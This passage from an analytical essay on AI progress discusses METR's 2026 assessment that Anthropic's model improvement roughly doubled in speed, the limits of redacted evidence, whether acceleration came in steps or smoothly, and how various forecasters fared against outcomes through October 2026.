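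People took much longer to become confident of this break than the simulations suggest. In its first report, in March 2025, METR mentioned a possible speed-up but had only six data points to support it, eleven months after the estimated date of the break. The update that confirmed the speed-up came in January 2026, 21 months after the break. By then, forecasts based on the two doubling times would have differed eightfold.

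### METR's study of Anthropic

Evidence of a second break comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

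METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

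The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A company that is catching up with its competitors can also improve faster than the field for a while, even if the field is not speeding up.

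METR's tentative view is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which only faster growth in compute could cause a lasting speed-up. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

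Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement. METR had less reason than the company to exaggerate or play down the result, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

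Anthropic's statements show how much can depend on a small difference near a threshold. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress had sped up 1.97-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The uncertainty in these estimates is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

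Unreleased models affect whether this break looks like a single jump or a lasting change in the rate of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out, because they kept rising at the faster rate. If he is right, the public record lags behind the companies' own, and outsiders should expect to learn of any further break later than the companies do.

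### Steady growth or acceleration?

Whether AI progress has been steady depends partly on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by more minutes each year, but the same progress is a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Neither measure shows anything like stasis. The index rose steadily and quickly for years before speeding up in 2024, and progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again since late 2025. If both estimates are right, Anthropic is now improving its models nearly four times as fast as the best models improved before April 2024. Using the 1.4-fold estimate of the second speedup for all developers, the figure is about 2.7.

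It is harder to say whether progress sped up in steps or smoothly. Ho and colleagues' method fits two straight lines with one break between them, so it produces a date even if the rate rose gradually, as does Paige's analysis of toolmaking. Reasoning models could plausibly have caused a step in 2024, but AI's growing role in research would probably have a more gradual effect.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annual rate, 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold,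 the total grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold. Hanson's growth modes work the same way, as a small, fast-growing sector gradually overtakes a large, slow-growing one. Someone who had tracked the companies separately could have predicted much of the rise in the total.

The 2024 break was not very surprising if we measure time in doublings. The time horizon had doubled about nine times between early 2019 and April 2024, about as many times as output doubled in Hanson's foraging mode. After nine doublings without a break, Laplace's rule gives a 9 percent chance of a break during the next doubling and a one-in-three chance within the next five. Nine doublings took foragers about two million years and AI developers about five years, so if breaks do depend on doublings, AI forecasters should expect one every few years.

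### Who forecast the past 18 months best?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

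| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
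| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's account of his own mistakes is more useful than the league table. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between it and the slower one. Over 21 months, the slower trend, with its seven-month doubling time, gives three doublings and the faster one gives six. If the faster trend held, a forecast of four and a half doublings would be too low by a factor of about 2.8. Todd also gave too little weight to a further acceleration. His forecasts improved after he moved fully to the faster trend at the end of 2025.

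This suggests that following the recent trend would have worked better than most people's judgement, and METR's data can be used to check this roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The seven-month doubling time would have predicted a little over three hours, and the three-and-a-half-month one about 11. But in early 2025 only a handful of data points supported the faster trend, so choosing it took judgement. A forecaster who simply extended the longest available trend would have been as far off as many of the experts.

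Judgement did worst where there was no trend to follow. Nobody had a graph of famous mathematical problems solved by AI, and the researchers' median forecast was wrong by 28 years. Expert opinion is also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two large surveys a year apart.

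Todd did not sort forecasters by method, so the scoring does not directly compare people who extended trends with people who relied on judgement. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that includes strong feedback from AI research, was among the most accurate forecasts, even though events moved only 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. Its accuracy owes something to causal reasoning as well as to trends. Whenever progress speeds up, the people who expected the most progress will look most accurate, whatever their reasons. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell who is well calibrated, and one 18-month episode does little to fix that. They recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities instead of only extending trends.

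Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. World output, the quantity in Christiano's doubling test, does not yet show a break.
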